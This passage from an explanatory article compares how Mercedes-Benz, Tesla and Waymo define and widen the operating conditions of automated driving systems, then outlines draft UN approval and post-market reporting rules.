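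Mercedes-Benz chose a much narrower ODD. Its Drive Pilot system, which German authorities approved in December 2021, let drivers look away from the road in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It worked only on suitable mapped roads in daylight and good weather, and not in tunnels or roadworks. Drivers had to take over when prompted. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h.

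Each of these limits removes a difficult condition, but together they leave very little driving for which the system can be used. Suppose a person drives for 250 hours a year and spends 30% of that time on suitable motorways. If traffic is dense enough for 15% of the motorway time, and 60% of that dense traffic occurs in daylight and dry weather, the system is available for 2.7% of all driving, or about seven hours a year. The buyer pays for the sensors and backup equipment however rarely they are useful.

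In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, a decision the German press attributed to weak demand and high costs. The company shifted its focus to a system that works in many more places but requires the driver to keep watching. The decision doesn't count against Drive Pilot's safety, but it shows that an ODD narrow enough to assure can be too narrow for the system to sell. The developer may then never collect the evidence it needs to widen the ODD.

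### Tesla and general training

Tesla has taken nearly the opposite approach. It sells a driving system that relies on cameras and a learned model, trains it for driving in general, and states few limits on road type or weather. Drivers can use the system on most types of road, but they must supervise it and are responsible for noticing when it can't handle a situation.

There is a strong case for training one system on all the parts, because many skills are needed on all roads, such as recognising a cyclist or predicting that a car will pull out. A system should learn to handle closed lanes, for example, from every road where they occur. If developers trained a separate system for each part, each would learn from less data, and none would learn much about the boundaries between parts.

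A large supervised fleet also encounters rare conditions sooner. If an event occurs once every 10 million km, a million cars each driving 30 km a day would encounter it about three times a day, while 4,488 robotaxis each driving 300 km a day would encounter it about once a week. Developers who define the parts in advance may also spend years refining distinctions that matter to people but not to the system, while general training lets the system learn its own distinctions.

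Developers have difficulty showing that the resulting system is safe without a supervisor, because supervised driving measures the person and the system together. The person may correct an error before anyone can tell what it would have caused. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's system after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A written ODD would have made the company address such conditions before selling the system, even if only by excluding them.

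Tesla also restricted the environment when it launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, even though it had trained its driving system for general use. The cars carried invited passengers within a limited area, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Waymo also trains one system for all its cities and types of weather, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much separate evidence a system needs before it drives alone in new conditions. A company can pool its evidence and expand quickly if good performance in one condition reliably predicts good performance in others. But if a system can drive 100 million miles well and still fail in one specific situation, the company needs to test that situation separately.

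Waymo's freeway record supports the more cautious view. Its cars had encountered cones and roadworks on city streets for years, yet they entered closed freeway lanes in two regions within months of the public launch. The cars may only have needed more freeway data, as a supporter of general training could argue, but Waymo would still have had to discover the gap. With a staged launch, it did so in five markets while it could still withdraw freeways from the service.

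Staging limits harm only if the company is willing to stop at a stage and the tests at that stage include the conditions that matter. Waymo went back to freeways after the June update and withdrew again only after another 11 entries and an order from the regulator.

### The UN rules

The United Nations rules of 24 June 2026 would make much of this process a condition of approval in countries that apply them. The draft texts that governments negotiated require a manufacturer to describe the ODD of each automated feature. The system must detect when it is reaching the edge of its ODD and respond safely, and it must not start driving outside it.

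The manufacturer must also support its claims with a safety case and show that it has a working system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. Authorities audit both and run their own tests on tracks and public roads. This approach suits a staged expansion better than a fixed set of tests would, because the manufacturer has to explain why its evidence covers the particular ODD it wants. It also requires authorities to have considerable expertise, enough to notice when a well-organised argument about freeways doesn't adequately address closures.

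After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The value of this reporting depends on what counts as a problem, since reports limited to crashes would have missed all 11 of Waymo's autumn entries. The rules would not directly bind Waymo in the United States, because the country isn't a party to the agreement behind the pending draft regulation and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval in advance.
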